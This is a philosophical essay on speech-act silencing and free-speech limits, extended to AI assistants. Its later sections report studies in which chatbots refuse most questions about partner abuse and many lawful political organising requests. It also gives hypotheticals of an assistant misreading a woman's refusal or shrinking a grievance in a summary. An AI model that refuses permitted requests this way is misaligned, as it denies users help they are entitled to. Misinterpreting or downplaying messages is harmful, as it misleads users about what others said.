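Schiller's own explanation is that a speaker who performs an act properly is entitled to certain results. A woman who properly refuses an advance is entitled to have the other person withdraw it, and both men deny her this. Entitlement also helps to exclude trivial cases. If Ian announces in Portuguese that there are bagels next door, and Steph doesn't speak Portuguese, he fails to tell her about the bagels. But she hasn't denied him anything he was entitled to, since he had no reason to think she would understand.

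The philosopher Kristie Dotson has described two further losses. In testimonial quieting, an audience doesn't recognize the speaker as someone who could know what she is talking about. The foreign-trained nurse who reported medication errors suffers this if her managers assume that nurses like her are unreliable. In testimonial smothering, a speaker cuts her own testimony short because she sees that her audience won't take it in properly. Suppose the nurse has noticed that most of the errors affect patients who don't speak English. The last time she mentioned language, her managers heard it as an accusation and stopped listening, so this time she reports the dosing errors but leaves out the pattern.

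Quieting is a form of discrediting, and smothering is close to deterrence. In both cases, the nurse's managers know that she is reporting an error, so Dotson's examples still hold even if step 2 of the original argument is false.

### Does a refusal need uptake?

Step 2 has drawn the most detailed criticism. Bird (2002), in *Illocutionary Silencing*, argues against Langton and Hornsby that a woman can refuse without uptake. Similarly, if a tenant writes to turn down a rent increase and her landlord misreads the letter as agreement, most people would say that she refused and he misunderstood. Daniel Jacobson, who replied to Langton in 1995, thinks that a speaker must at most aim at uptake. For him, a warning is whatever a competent hearer would take to be an unambiguous warning. McGowan gives a similar example in which a police officer signals an order to pull over. The motorist is arguably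 required to stop even if he has no idea what the signal means.

Hornsby and Langton's reply turns part of this dispute into one about words. They accept that words such as "warn" and "refuse" may apply even when the hearer doesn't grasp the speaker's point. But they use "the illocutionary act of refusing" to mean a refusal that fully succeeds, and they think this requires the hearer to recognise it. They also doubt that Jacobson's competent hearer adds anything. If a competent hearer is someone who would recognise what the speaker intends, then his test still depends on the speaker's intention.

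Mikkola (2011), in *Illocution, Silencing and the Act of Refusal*, also defends Hornsby and Langton against Bird. McGowan's defence is simpler. She thinks Hornsby and Langton are really interested in communicating a refusal, and nobody can communicate a refusal to a man who doesn't recognise it. Her defence works whatever one decides about the tenant's letter.

The defence has a drawback, however, because it requires a change to step 1. If the woman did refuse in the ordinary sense, a critic can say that she kept her power to refuse and lacked only a hearer who understood. Step 1 must then be that freedom of speech includes some protection for speakers' ability to make themselves understood. West's brain chip example suggests that it should, at least where somebody has deliberately taken that ability away. It is harder to say whether it also protects people whose hearers have picked up bad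 ideas from films, and the answer affects whether silencing could ever justify a restriction.

Jacobson also objects that if the woman in Langton's example didn't refuse, then it seems that she consented, and so the man did not rape her. That would be an absurd and ugly result for a feminist argument. But people can fail to refuse without consenting. A sleeping woman neither refuses nor consents, and a man who has sex with her rapes her. Hornsby and Langton add that a person consents only if she intends to, so a man's belief that she has consented is never enough to make it true. His belief may affect whether a court convicts him, but they treat that as a separate matter.

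Finlayson thinks this reply is correct but not the most effective one available. Jacobson could ask why, if a man's uptake helps settle whether "no" counts as a refusal, it can't also make "no" count as a "yes". Harrison and Tanter (2024), in *Whose Uptake Matters?*, find this kind of problem in any theory on which the hearer's uptake largely determines which act a speaker performs. Hornsby and Langton can avoid it because they treat uptake as necessary for refusal but never sufficient for consent. On their view, a hearer can make a speaker's act fail but can't perform a different one on her behalf.

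Kukla's example is harder to fit into this reply. Kukla describes a manager whose male staff hear her orders as requests, and thinks their response can turn the orders into requests. If that's right, hearers do sometimes change which act a speaker performs, against the speaker's will. Anyone who accepts this account needs a further reason why hearers can't turn a speaker's words into consent in the same way. The most promising reason is probably that consent exists to give people control over what others do to them, and it couldn't do that if others could supply it.

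### Finlayson's complaint

Even if the argument is coherent, its central example may be rare. The legal philosopher Leslie Green calls rape by sincere misunderstanding "almost certainly the least likely form of date rape". Jacobson also finds it unlikely, and Langton has conceded that she doesn't know how common it is.

Finlayson agrees that rape doesn't generally happen through misunderstanding. The closest documented example she can find is the English case *DPP v Morgan* (1975). A husband invited his friends home to have sex with his wife and told them that if she resisted, she would be pretending. The men claimed to have believed him, but the jury convicted them, and Finlayson takes the verdict to mean that the men knew her refusal was genuine.

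But Finlayson thinks that critics who ask how often it happens have missed the point. She treats Langton's example as a teaching device, like the plastic models that medical students use to learn anatomy. When Austin imagined a wedding that misfired because the vicar was a monkey in disguise, nobody objected that this hardly ever happens. Langton's example is supposed to illustrate how what people say about women affects how others see them, and so what women can do by speaking.

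Finlayson blames speech-act theory for obscuring this. Philosophers have spent decades arguing about whether women suffer illocutionary disablement or perlocutionary frustration, and she doubts that the two would feel any different to the woman. MacKinnon regards both terms as descriptions of cause and effect, with fewer steps between them in illocution. MacKinnon's original claim was about unequal power, and people can understand it without Austin, so Finlayson's advice is "MacKinnon, not Austin!" If women have low status, others will discount their protests, sometimes by mishearing them and sometimes by ignoring them.

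Finlayson makes a good point that many objections to the rape example concern details that don't matter much to MacKinnon's broader claim. But the broader claim is also harder to test. Finlayson accepts that nobody can settle it by rereading Austin, since it concerns what happens to women. She also accepts that it applies to far more than pornography, including ordinary films, books and music. That breadth doesn't worry her, because she thinks people can criticise and fight material they shouldn't censor. But it would be a problem for a company writing a content policy, which has to say which outputs its assistant should refuse.

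Langton and Hornsby's version is narrow enough to test, and it is probably right as a claim about what speech can do. The flood warden's case shows that one person's words can prevent another's from working. There is much less evidence that pornography does this on a large scale by making men fail to recognize women's refusals. The teenagers' remarks and the *Morgan* case fit at least as well with men understanding a refusal and thinking it doesn't matter.

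### When an assistant's output could disable speech

An assistant's output disables a speaker's speech in this sense only if she is trying to do something that depends on her hearers' recognition, she has made her meaning reasonably clear, and they miss it partly because of the output. Caponetto's narrower definition would also require the failure to be systematic and unjust.

The 200 insults aimed at the reporter don't meet these conditions. They may drive her to stop covering the council, but readers of her articles will still know that she is reporting on it. The sexual image of the councillor is also more likely to deter or discredit her than to disable her speech. To disable it, the image would have to lead her colleagues to misunderstand what she was doing when she objected to a motion or turned down an advance.

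The essay about the religious group comes closer, depending on what it argues. If it persuades people that members are ignorant or biased, readers will disbelieve what members tell them, which is discrediting. But if it argues that the religion teaches its followers to deceive outsiders, readers who accept the essay will think a member who publicly condemns a terrorist attack is only pretending to condemn it. This is what McGowan calls sincerity silencing. The member can't easily escape it by speaking more plainly, because a liar would speak plainly too.

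After enough satirical videos of the prime minister, viewers might mistake a real emergency announcement for satire, as a theatre audience might mistake an actor's real cry of "Fire!" for part of the play. Deepfakes also attribute to people things they never said, which is a separate problem. Langton warns that widespread lying, and talk by people who don't care whether what they say is true, can destroy the habits of truthfulness that make it possible for people to tell each other things. She includes "machines, robot algorithms" among the sources of damaging speech but doesn't develop the point.

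In all these examples, a single output makes very little difference. One essay won't change what a whole society hears, and pornography is said to affect its viewers over years. A company might have a stronger reason to act if its assistant wrote the same claim for thousands of users, but it would still need evidence that readers had changed how they understood the group, which would be hard to get.

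An assistant can disable speech much more directly when a hearer asks it what a speaker meant. Suppose a man pastes in a message that reads "Thanks, but I'd rather not" and asks what the woman who sent it means. If the assistant says she is playing hard to get, he may miss a refusal he would otherwise have understood. The assistant also has something like the authority that critics say pornographers lack, because he has asked it to interpret her words and may accept its answer.

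Or suppose a manager has an AI assistant summarise her staff's emails, and it turns a formal grievance about unpaid overtime into "some feedback on the rota". The employee has complained clearly and in writing, but her manager doesn't know it. A company could detect such failures by comparing summaries with the original messages, and could check whether the failures are more common for people who write in a particular dialect. But a rule against helping users to silence people would not catch either case, because neither the man nor the manager is trying to silence anyone.

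## Would silencing justify restricting the speech that causes it?

Someone can agree that speech silences people and still think the law should not restrict it. People often lose things because of other people's lawful choices. A new bakery may put the one next door out of business, but hardly anyone thinks that is a reason to close the new one. Those who want to restrict speech because it silences people have to show that losing the power to speak is different from losing customers.

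The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several questions that defenders of any speech law must answer. Do speakers have a moral duty not to engage in the speech it restricts? Would the law cause too much collateral damage, by frightening people who have done nothing wrong or by giving officials a power they will abuse? Could something milder, such as answering the speaker, work instead? Liberal critics of the silencing view have raised objections on each question, mostly with governments in mind.

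### A right to be understood

In the early 1990s the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the silencing argument works only if freedom of speech includes a right to circumstances that encourage people to speak, and a right to have others grasp and respect what they mean. He denied that it includes these rights, which he thought no society could enforce. Americans ridicule creationists and people who think the earth is flat, for example. The ridicule probably discourages some of them from speaking and makes others less willing to listen, but it doesn't violate anyone's freedom of speech.

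Hornsby and Langton reply that they are asking for much less. A speaker needs hearers who can give uptake, but they needn't agree with her or like her. The man who thinks the earth is flat has such hearers. People laugh at him because they understand him. A woman doesn't have such a hearer when a man mistakes her "no" for part of a game.

Caroline West, who came up with the brain-chip example, defended a similar requirement in 2003. She argued that speech isn't fully free unless its audience can at least comprehend it, so people can interfere with speech by blocking comprehension as well as by blocking printing or distribution. This requirement can give speakers a complaint against people who block comprehension without obliging strangers to make an effort to understand.

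Hornsby and Langton's reply to Dworkin seems right, but it protects only a narrow kind of speech power. Drawing on Bird, Rachman argues in *Does Pornography Silence Women?* that if a speaker's freedom included success in persuading people, nobody could ever permissibly find an argument unconvincing. The reply therefore covers illocutionary disablement, which there is little evidence of happening on a large scale, but not most discrediting, which is probably far more common.

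Restricting speech because it deters other speakers needs a separate defence. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, who argues that some speech, including some hate speech, intimidates people into silence, and that restricting it may therefore help them express themselves. Dworkin's objection is weaker here because a reporter who receives 200 insults from one man isn't asking anyone to encourage her. She was already writing, and he has made it harder for her to continue.

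### Whether a liberal has to accept the argument

Leslie Green and Daniel Jacobson deny that the silencing argument rests on liberal premises. Hornsby and Langton say that anyone who believes in free speech should take the argument seriously, because it appeals to a freedom that liberals already defend. Jacobson replies that the freedom liberals defend is freedom of locution, the freedom to say meaningful words, which leaves hearers free to interpret the words as they like.

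Ronzoni (2024), in *Pornography as Illocutionary Harm*, thinks he is partly right. She agrees with Hornsby and Langton that free speech protects certain acts, such as expressing an opinion, and not the words themselves. But a law that bans the words also stops people from using them to express an opinion.

Liberals also give reasons for protecting speech that go beyond the freedom to utter words. Howard and Simpson group these reasons under autonomy, democracy and truth. They quote Alexander Meiklejohn, an American philosopher who thought democracies should hear out even their enemies, "not because they desire to speak, but because we need to hear". Residents who need to hear a flood warning lose as much if pranksters stop them from recognising it as if the council bans it. Reiff (2024), in *The liberal conception of free speech and its limits*, goes further and argues that liberals who strongly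 protect lies and hate speech misunderstand the role of free speech in a liberal society.

The premises therefore look liberal enough. The conclusion is harder for many liberals to accept, because they treat free speech as a limit on what a government may do, not as something it should maximise. Most people treat promises in a similar way, and wouldn't usually break one of their own so that two other people will keep theirs. Howard and Simpson report that the legal scholars Robert Post and James Weinstein think a government loses some of its democratic status if it silences particular views, even if public debate improves as a result. MacKinnon said that she had "the same social goal" as other defenders of free speech but cared about different speakers, though Post could answer that free speech was never a goal in that sense.

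Defenders of the silencing view can reasonably reply that governments already do more than leave speakers alone. If a crowd threatens to attack a woman giving a speech, the police should hold the crowd back, and withdrawing the police would not respect her free speech. John Stuart Mill worried about pressure from neighbours as well as officials. A philosophy blog post, Love of All Wisdom's *the paradox of free speech* (2026), applies his worry to social media, where mobs can form without a leader. It argues that permanent exile from a community can be worse than a few months in jail, and treats the doxxing of outspoken women as a violation of free speech.

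But Mill's worry doesn't settle which social pressures the law should stop. Doxxing exposes people to danger, which is reason enough for a government to forbid it. Shunning can silence people too, but it consists largely of people choosing whom to spend time with, and a government could hardly forbid it without making that choice for them.

### Criticism that works

Most effective criticism lowers somebody's standing. If that counts as silencing, and silencing is a reason to restrict speech, then there seems to be a reason to restrict ordinary argument. An exchange Lepoutre describes in *Hate Speech in Public Discourse* illustrates the problem. In 2015 David Rachline, a senator from France's far-right National Front, criticised the justice minister, Christiane Taubira, for advocating humane treatment of criminals. Taubira answered that his political family was always looking for scapegoats,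 and promised to fight to keep it out of power. Most of the Senate stood and applauded. Lepoutre admires the speech because it publicly isolated Rachline's ideology. But if any loss of standing justified a restriction, there would be a case for restricting Taubira's reply.

One possible limit is to restrict only speech that is intended to silence someone. The resident who wants insults "so she stops writing about us" intends to silence the reporter, whereas an honest critic may only want her to check her facts. The encyclopedia describes a related proposal that speech crimes should require a specific intention, so that careless but honest speakers would have less to fear. But purpose is an unreliable guide. A journalist who exposes a corrupt mayor may want him to resign and never give another speech. And people can silence others without meaning to, as the tourist office did when it buried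 the resident's photographs of sewage under 4,000 cheerful posts about the summer fair.

How speech silences someone is a better guide to whether it should be restricted. An accurate critique damages the reporter only if readers weigh it and decide that she made mistakes, but two hundred insults can wear her down even if nobody finds them persuasive. Fake flood wardens succeed by deceiving people, and the 4,000 posts succeed by volume. A government can restrict these methods without deciding whose opinion is right, so a liberal can accept at least some such restrictions. But this reasoning doesn't support restricting the essay arguing that members of a religious group should not be believed, because the essay works by convincing its readers, however bad its arguments are.

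A third possibility is to count only systematic disadvantage. Ronzoni defines silencing as systematically depriving people of the capacity to perform speech acts that they have a rightful claim to perform. On this definition, Rachline has no complaint, because he can still speak in the Senate and has no rightful claim to have other senators accept his views. The religious group probably does have a complaint. But someone has to decide who has a rightful claim to what, and people who disagree about politics will often disagree about this too. The definition may also exclude the reporter, because the resident is attacking one woman for her articles, not for belonging to any group.

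Of the three, method is probably the best basis for a legal limit, and an openly stated purpose can serve as supporting evidence. Systematic disadvantage is more useful for judging how serious a silence is. A society loses more if it stops believing every nurse who trained abroad than if it stops believing one nurse, but a columnist who argues that these nurses exaggerate is still making an argument that other people can answer.

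### Who would apply the law

Even a well-defined restriction needs officials to enforce it, and they may not share the aims of the people who asked for it. In 1984 MacKinnon and the feminist writer Andrea Dworkin drafted an anti-pornography ordinance for Indianapolis. According to Rachman, they thought pornography subordinated women, while the conservative council that invited them thought it offended Christian morality. A federal court struck down the ordinance, so it is unknown which concern would have guided its enforcement.

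Canadian officials have used a speech restriction against some of the people it was supposed to protect. In *R v Butler* (1992), Canada's Supreme Court upheld the country's obscenity law on the ground that some pornography harms women and their equality, as a feminist legal group had urged. Within months, Toronto police charged a gay and lesbian bookshop over *Bad Attitude*, a magazine of lesbian erotica made by and for women, and a court convicted the shop. In 2000 the Supreme Court found that customs officers had discriminated against another gay and lesbian bookshop, Little Sister's in Vancouver, when they held up its imports. Officers had begun seizing its stock before *Butler*, so the new rationale didn't create their prejudice, but it did little to restrain them.

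Lepoutre also cites the legal scholar Eric Heinze, who notes that weakly democratic governments sometimes use hate speech bans to punish minorities who speak out against dominant ethnic majorities. Such cases seem much rarer in stable democracies, although France fined a mayor for advocating a boycott of Israel. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who defends hate speech laws, thinks critics exaggerate the danger and are too pessimistic about governments' motives.

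Lepoutre answers that well-meaning officials will make mistakes too. Waldron wants to ban attacks on people's dignity and permit speech that merely offends them. But Lepoutre thinks officials will often have to judge by how the targets feel, and a believer may feel equally humiliated by a cartoon of a prophet and by an attack on her own standing as a citizen. A law against silencing would face a similar and possibly worse problem. A court would have to decide whether the reporter stopped because of the insults, the pay or boredom with council meetings. Powerful people could also claim that their critics had silenced them.

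These dangers may be a reason to keep some moral duties out of the law. Howard (2026), in *Setting Fire to Reason*, uses incitement as his main example and rejects both near-absolute free speech and sweeping bans. He argues that the duties we owe each other limit the right to free speech, but that whether those limits should become law depends on the particular regulation and the risk that governments will abuse it. One could therefore think that the resident wrongs the reporter and still oppose a law against silencing.

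### The heckler and the chair

Some restrictions on speech for the sake of speech are so ordinary that few people call them censorship. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that a society may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty. One of his examples was the rules of order in a debate, which stop people from speaking whenever they like, but without which discussion would be worth much less.

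H. L. A. Hart replied in 1973 that this was a poor description of what the rules achieve. Langton quotes his objection that the rules don't secure "a greater or more extensive liberty" but a liberty to do something more valuable. A ban on heckling takes away the liberty to interrupt and protects the liberty to finish a speech. Nobody can tell by counting which liberty is larger. The chairman protects the speech because reasoned debate is worth more than heckling.

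Hart also argued that giving everybody a liberty exposes each of them to harms from others' use of it, including pain, suffering and interference with other liberties. In Langton's terms, libel is a conflict between free speech and a different value, whereas heckling is a conflict between two uses of free speech. Hart thought that in either case we have to ask which matters more.

If his argument is right, restricting speech to protect speech is not paradoxical. But defenders of the silencing view then can't claim simply to be increasing the total amount of freedom. They have to say that the reporter's articles are worth more than the resident's insults. That is easy enough to say about insults, but harder to say about a crude, sincere pamphlet attacking her newspaper, and many liberals don't want a government making that judgement at all.

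A debate also has features that most public discussion lacks. Its members have agreed to discuss a motion, must finish by ten o'clock, and can replace the chairman if he is unfair. The heckler usually gets a turn to speak. The rule limits when he may speak, not what he may say, and traditional liberals accept limits of that kind. Howard and Simpson give the example of a rule against mass protests in a residential area at 2 a.m.

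Public discussion has no chair and no agreed agenda. Meiklejohn used the town meeting as his model of free speech, and Post objected that citizens also need to be free to argue about what the meeting should discuss. A man who keeps interrupting a discussion of flower beds to shout about the river may be a nuisance, or he may be the only person there who has noticed that the river is rising. Heckling may also be the only option for someone nobody will invite to speak.

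Hart's comparison fits best where space is scarce and a rule can apply regardless of opinion. In a hall, only one person can be heard at a time. A hashtag can hold any number of posts, but readers will look at only the first few, so limiting each account to ten posts a day would work a little like a chairman's rule against interruptions. The limit would have held back the tourist office's 4,000 posts, and it would also apply to a campaigner against sewage who posted as often.

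### Speech as a method of censorship

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks defenders of free speech should pay much more attention to floods of speech and organised abuse. In a 2017 essay he asked whether the First Amendment, which forbids the US government to abridge freedom of speech, was obsolete. American courts developed much of their free speech law in the twentieth century, when reaching a large audience was expensive and the government was the most obvious threat to those who did. Publishing is now cheap, and speakers compete for attention. Someone who wants to suppress an opinion may therefore find it easier to attack the speaker or distract her audience than to ban her words.

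Wu describes troll armies that abuse critics until they withdraw, and floods of material that draw attention away from those critics. The Chinese government provides the clearest example of flooding. In 2017 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that it fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of these posts praise the country or change the subject instead of arguing with critics, much as the posts about the summer fair did on a very small scale.

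Wu worries that the First Amendment gives little protection against these methods. It restrains the government, not private abusers, and courts may treat the abuse as protected speech. He proposes, among other measures, holding the government responsible when officials encourage private attacks on critics, and using laws against threats and stalking more to protect journalists.

Wu's argument avoids many of the difficulties with the argument about pornography. It doesn't depend on a theory of speech acts, and a journalist can object to a campaign designed to drive her out without claiming a right to encouragement.

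But his argument is much stronger when someone organises the campaign. Suppose 4,000 people read an article, dislike it and each send its author one rude message. She may suffer as much as if one man had sent them all, but no single reader did much, and it would be hard to justify punishing any of them for the total. A volume limit could also stop a legitimate protest. If 4,000 parents each send the council a postcard about a school closure, councillors can learn from the number of postcards how many parents object. If one man uses an assistant to write 200 insults that seem to come from different people, the number of insults exaggerates how many people are hostile. That difference gives a government or a company a reason to treat the two cases differently, whatever it thinks of the school or the reporter.

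### Taking the power out of the words

Ronzoni rejects censorship, by which she means a ban on publishing or distributing pornography, even though she accepts most of Langton's account of pornography. She accepts that pornographers could have informal authority over some teenagers, and adds that they needn't want it. In the film *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, a crowd insists that Brian is its prophet and treats even his protest as a religious teaching.

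Ronzoni thinks that if pornographers have this authority, the wrong lies in what their words have the power to do, and the remedy is to remove that power without restricting the words. She uses one of Langton's examples, a country where a husband can divorce his wife by saying "I divorce you" three times, but a wife can't do the same. Reformers would change the effect of the sentence without banning it, so the husband could still say it as often as he liked, but this would no longer divorce his wife.

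Informal authority is harder to remove, because there's no law to repeal. Ronzoni suggests better sex education, consent workshops, public money for other kinds of erotica, and rules that make pornography more expensive or harder for teenagers to reach. She also thinks her argument is compatible with MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin's proposal to make pornographers liable to civil lawsuits. That brings her position closer to censorship than she suggests, because a large enough damages award can close a publisher as effectively as a ban.

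Ronzoni's strongest argument against a ban is that it might not work. A judge who stays silent can't pass sentence that day, but a teenager who has learned from pornography that women say "no" without meaning it won't forget this when pornography is banned. Ronzoni would accept a ban as a last resort, given strong evidence that it would work and that milder measures almost certainly wouldn't. Her example is the suppression of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* in post-war Germany. Since most liberals already accept restrictions in such extreme cases, she concludes that the silencing argument doesn't give them a new reason for censorship.

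Her approach suits some kinds of silencing much better than others. The town could deal with the fake flood wardens by marking the real warden's account, and people would still recognise a warning even if the pranksters went on joking. But the resident can waste the reporter's morning without having any authority over her. His messages take an hour to clear because there are 200 of them, and the only way to save her that hour is to reduce the number she has to read.

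### Answering speech with more speech

Langton once doubted that women could fight speech with more speech if pornography had silenced them. Ronzoni answers that such silencing is rarely complete. In *Planet of the Apes* (1968), a captured astronaut argues for his own rationality. Hardline apes say he is only parroting, but some others begin to wonder, and he gains allies. Men can also speak up for women whom other men misunderstand.

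Lepoutre develops a different answer for hate speech. He accepts Waldron's view that hate speech attacks its targets' dignity by denying them public assurance that other citizens accept them as equals. He also accepts that it's unfair to leave the reply to the targets. He notes in *Can "More Speech" Counter Ignorant Speech?* that targets rarely answer, and may lack the authority to be effective when they do. If someone puts up a poster saying that the town wants a small minority gone, a member of that minority can't credibly reply for the whole town.

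Lepoutre, following the political theorist Corey Brettschneider, wants much of the response to silencing speech to come from governments. A mayor or other official can condemn particular statements, and governments can also put up monuments, teach children about the Holocaust and fund civil rights groups. Private organisations can respond too. Alkiviadou describes a campaign in which one such organisation, Criola, copied racist online comments onto billboards in the neighbourhoods they came from. Some of the people who saw them apologised.

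Counterspeech is less effective against coded language, as Lepoutre admits. If a politician says "inner cities" and means black Americans, many listeners won't notice, and someone who points it out may get the blame for bringing up race. But he thinks bans are even less effective. They give hateful groups a reason to invent codes, and lawmakers can't keep up. When Germany banned the slogan "Blood and Honour", the far-right NPD adopted "Glory and Honour". A law broad enough to catch every code would have to ban ordinary words such as "welfare".

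He similarly compares how governments could abuse counterspeech and bans. A hypocritical government could use counterspeech against people who deserve support, as when prominent American politicians called the slogan "Black Lives Matter" racist. Such counterspeech can damage a movement's credibility and so silence people to some degree. But the movement's members could still explain what they meant, and did. If the government had banned the slogan, they couldn't have used it to make their case.

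Some defenders of hate speech laws value them mainly as a public statement that racism is wrong. Lepoutre (2020), in *Hate speech laws*, argues that governments can usually make the same statement without banning speech, for example through anti-discrimination laws or an expensive new public holiday. He concludes that a ban adds something distinctive only if it deters people. The evidence for deterrence is poor. Researchers in Australia found that hate speech had hardly decreased since the country introduced its laws, and had increased in some settings, although most of the targeted groups they interviewed valued the laws as a statement of support. Lepoutre leaves open that some bans are justified, but thinks their defenders should concentrate on showing that they deter.

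His argument for counterspeech concerns dignity, and he leaves open how far it extends to other harms. It probably extends to much discrediting, because an official who defends foreign-trained nurses with good evidence can restore some of their credibility. Counterspeech helps much less against deterrence. A mayor's praise might comfort a teacher who gets abusive phone calls, but it won't stop the calls. More speech may make drowning out worse. If 500 sympathetic residents post under the hashtag to say how important the sewage photographs are, the photographs will be even harder to find.

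### Values and facts

Better evidence would change some of these people's minds. Ronzoni and Lepoutre both leave room for bans that work where milder measures fail, so their disagreement with Waldron is partly about what bans and counterspeech achieve. Researchers can test counterspeech in experiments and study whether people return to public life after someone stops the abuse. How often officials misuse speech laws is also a question of fact, although future officials' behavior is hard to predict.

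Ronald Dworkin and Post would be much harder to persuade with evidence. If a government wrongs people by suppressing their opinions, proof that a ban brought ten reporters back to work would show only that the government gained something by wronging them. Someone who thinks free speech is a goal would see the reporters' return as a strong argument for the ban. The two sides disagree about what a government owes to people whose views it dislikes.

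Many cases involve disagreement about both facts and values. Researchers could find out whether nurses who trained abroad report medication errors as accurately as other nurses. If these nurses do, managers who discount their reports are making a mistake, and newspaper columnists who encourage the mistake are spreading a falsehood. But research can't determine how many nurses must lose their credibility before a government may stop a columnist from writing about them.

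## Is an assistant's refusal a form of censorship?

That disagreement is about what a government may do to a columnist. The company behind an assistant can't fine her or send her to prison. If its assistant won't help with her column, she can still write it herself, and the resident who wants 200 insults can still write them himself.

Some objections to a law against silencing are therefore much weaker against a company's rule. Post thinks a government loses some of its democratic status when it silences a view, but OpenAI has no democratic status. A court would have to establish why the reporter stopped writing before it punished anyone, but an assistant that declines a request withholds only its own help, so the company can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

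A company may also have speech rights of its own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court reasoned that social media platforms make "expressive choices" when they decide which posts to show. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks a company's decision about what its chatbot may produce is arguably expressive for the same reason. But he notes that American law usually treats conduct as expression only if an audience would recognise a message in it, and few users see a message in a ban on spam. A simpler defence of such restrictions does not depend on whether they are expressive. A gardening forum may exclude posts unrelated to gardening, as the encyclopedia entry *Content Moderation* points out, and people who want to discuss football can go elsewhere.

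### Helping with someone else's wrong

People often decline to help with things they wouldn't want the police to stop. A speechwriter may refuse to write a wedding toast that humiliates the groom's former wife without thinking the toast should be illegal. Similarly, a company could accept every liberal objection to a law against silencing and still keep its assistant from writing insults that silence people.

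Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, makes this idea more precise. He argues that platforms have a duty to defend people from harm when they can do so at reasonable cost, and a duty to avoid complicity in their users' wrongful speech. He thinks a platform can become complicit just by providing a space where it can foresee that users will commit wrongs, so it has to moderate to avoid complicity. His argument seems to apply with more force to assistants, because an assistant would write the resident's insults for him, while a platform only carries what he has written.

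But complicity requires a wrong, and the argument doesn't establish which ways of silencing people are wrong. If the reporter gives up after reading one harsh, accurate critique, an assistant that helped write it has contributed to her silence, but not obviously to a wrong. The company first has to judge whether the user's method or purpose was wrong.

A test based on foresight also has to specify how much foresight is enough. A company with hundreds of millions of users can be certain that some of them use its assistant to harass people, but few people would conclude that the assistant should stop writing letters. A duty to defend people when the burden is reasonable is more workable. Under that duty, the company has to weigh the burdens of prevention, including the help that innocent users lose when the assistant refuses them by mistake.

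### What users, readers and targets have at stake

Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024), in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, argue that generative AI serves the same interests as other speech. It gives speakers new ways to express themselves, and audiences can find its products informative or beautiful. They accept that nobody needs AI to speak freely, but add that nobody needs social media either, and people still have a strong claim to use it. They conclude that denying citizens the tool is objectionable without a good enough reason. They were arguing against a ban on all AI-generated posts, but a refusal also denies someone the tool, if only for one task.

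Fisher has since become more sceptical of what users create with AI. According to Brown, she argues that users control too little of the output to count as its sole authors, so it lacks the expressive value of human writing and doesn't deserve the same protection. This seems right about the 200 insults, since the resident contributed one sentence, but much less so about a tenant who writes English badly, dictates a three-page letter to the council about the damp in his flat and asks an assistant to tidy it up. Almost everything in the letter is his, and he may have no other way of getting the council to take it seriously.

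Readers also have an interest, and the first reader is often the user. Brown notes that a chatbot's refusal leaves users free to ask whatever they like, but may affect their right to receive information. He cites a 1972 case in which the US government refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom a university had invited to speak. The Supreme Court acknowledged that this limited the rights of the people who wanted to hear him. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, similarly argues that although an AI system isn't human, restricting it can raise serious free speech issues when the restriction affects human speakers or listeners.

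But a right to information doesn't clearly favour fewer restrictions. In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, Brown imagines a government that bans chatbots unless they offer diverse views on controversial issues. If the right protects people from interference, the ban violates it. If the right requires governments to make sure citizens are well informed, it may require something like the ban.

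A refusal is supposed to help the people being written about. The reporter would be better off if no assistant wrote the insults. But she also writes about named people for a living, often unkindly. If she asks an assistant to sharpen a paragraph about a councillor's expenses, a filter that flags hostile text about real people may block her request too. A clumsy rule could take up more of her time than the resident did.

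### A few companies and a billion users

The speechwriter's refusal does little damage because the client can hire someone else. But a few companies provide AI assistants to more than a billion people, so one rule can make a subject harder to write about for a large share of them at once.

Philosophers have debated a similar question about social media. Brown quotes Matthew Kramer, who holds that a company must respect freedom of expression while it controls a public forum. Brown argues that hiding a post from people's feeds needs a justification just as deleting it does, because most people speak in order to be heard. Neither argument applies directly to a private chat, which is not a public forum. But many posts now begin in a chat, and a company can influence a forum by influencing what people bring to it.

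*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how refusals differ from the deletion of posts. A platform deletes particular items, while a restriction on an assistant applies to every request it covers, however the user words it. The restriction also affects ordinary tasks such as drafting, organising and translating, which platforms never policed. Refusals are harder to observe because only the user sees them, whereas researchers can find and count deleted posts.

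OpenAI gives a related reason for restraint. The company says that if its models followed only the instructions it thought were good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

The power of one company's rule depends on what other companies do, and their refusal rates differ enormously. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) reports a test in which six AI systems received the same 1,600 prompts about abuse between partners. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% of them, while four others, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat, refused fewer than 1%. The answers repeatedly played down the abuse or shifted responsibility for it. A user whom ChatGPT refused could have got an answer from Gemini. This weakens both the charge of censorship and the case for refusing, since a determined harasser can also switch products.

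A single company's refusal is usually not censorship in the sense that worries Post. It comes closer when every major assistant refuses the same thing, because readers then lose much of what they would lose under a ban. If a government orders the refusal, the government is censoring through the company.

### Refusals of lawful political requests

Liu and colleagues tested how ten models respond to 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as criticising a policy or organising a petition. They wrote the requests in sets of three that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, so the same petition might concern Beijing, Washington or an invented town.

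The four models from American companies, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused none of the requests set in a foreign democracy and 22.9% of those set in China. The four from Chinese companies refused 24.0% of the requests set in a foreign democracy and 86.1% of those set in China. In one example, the Chinese model Kimi gave a user a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

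China requires AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability, which could explain the Chinese models' behaviour. The experiment can't confirm this, because models from the two countries also differ in their training data and in many other ways. The American figure is harder to explain. Nearly all of the American models' refusals concerned organising people. They refused 15.0% of those requests, but only 0.5% of requests to express an opinion. Perhaps they refused because organisers in China can get into serious trouble, but a refusal still denies help to a Chinese citizen who has already weighed that danger.

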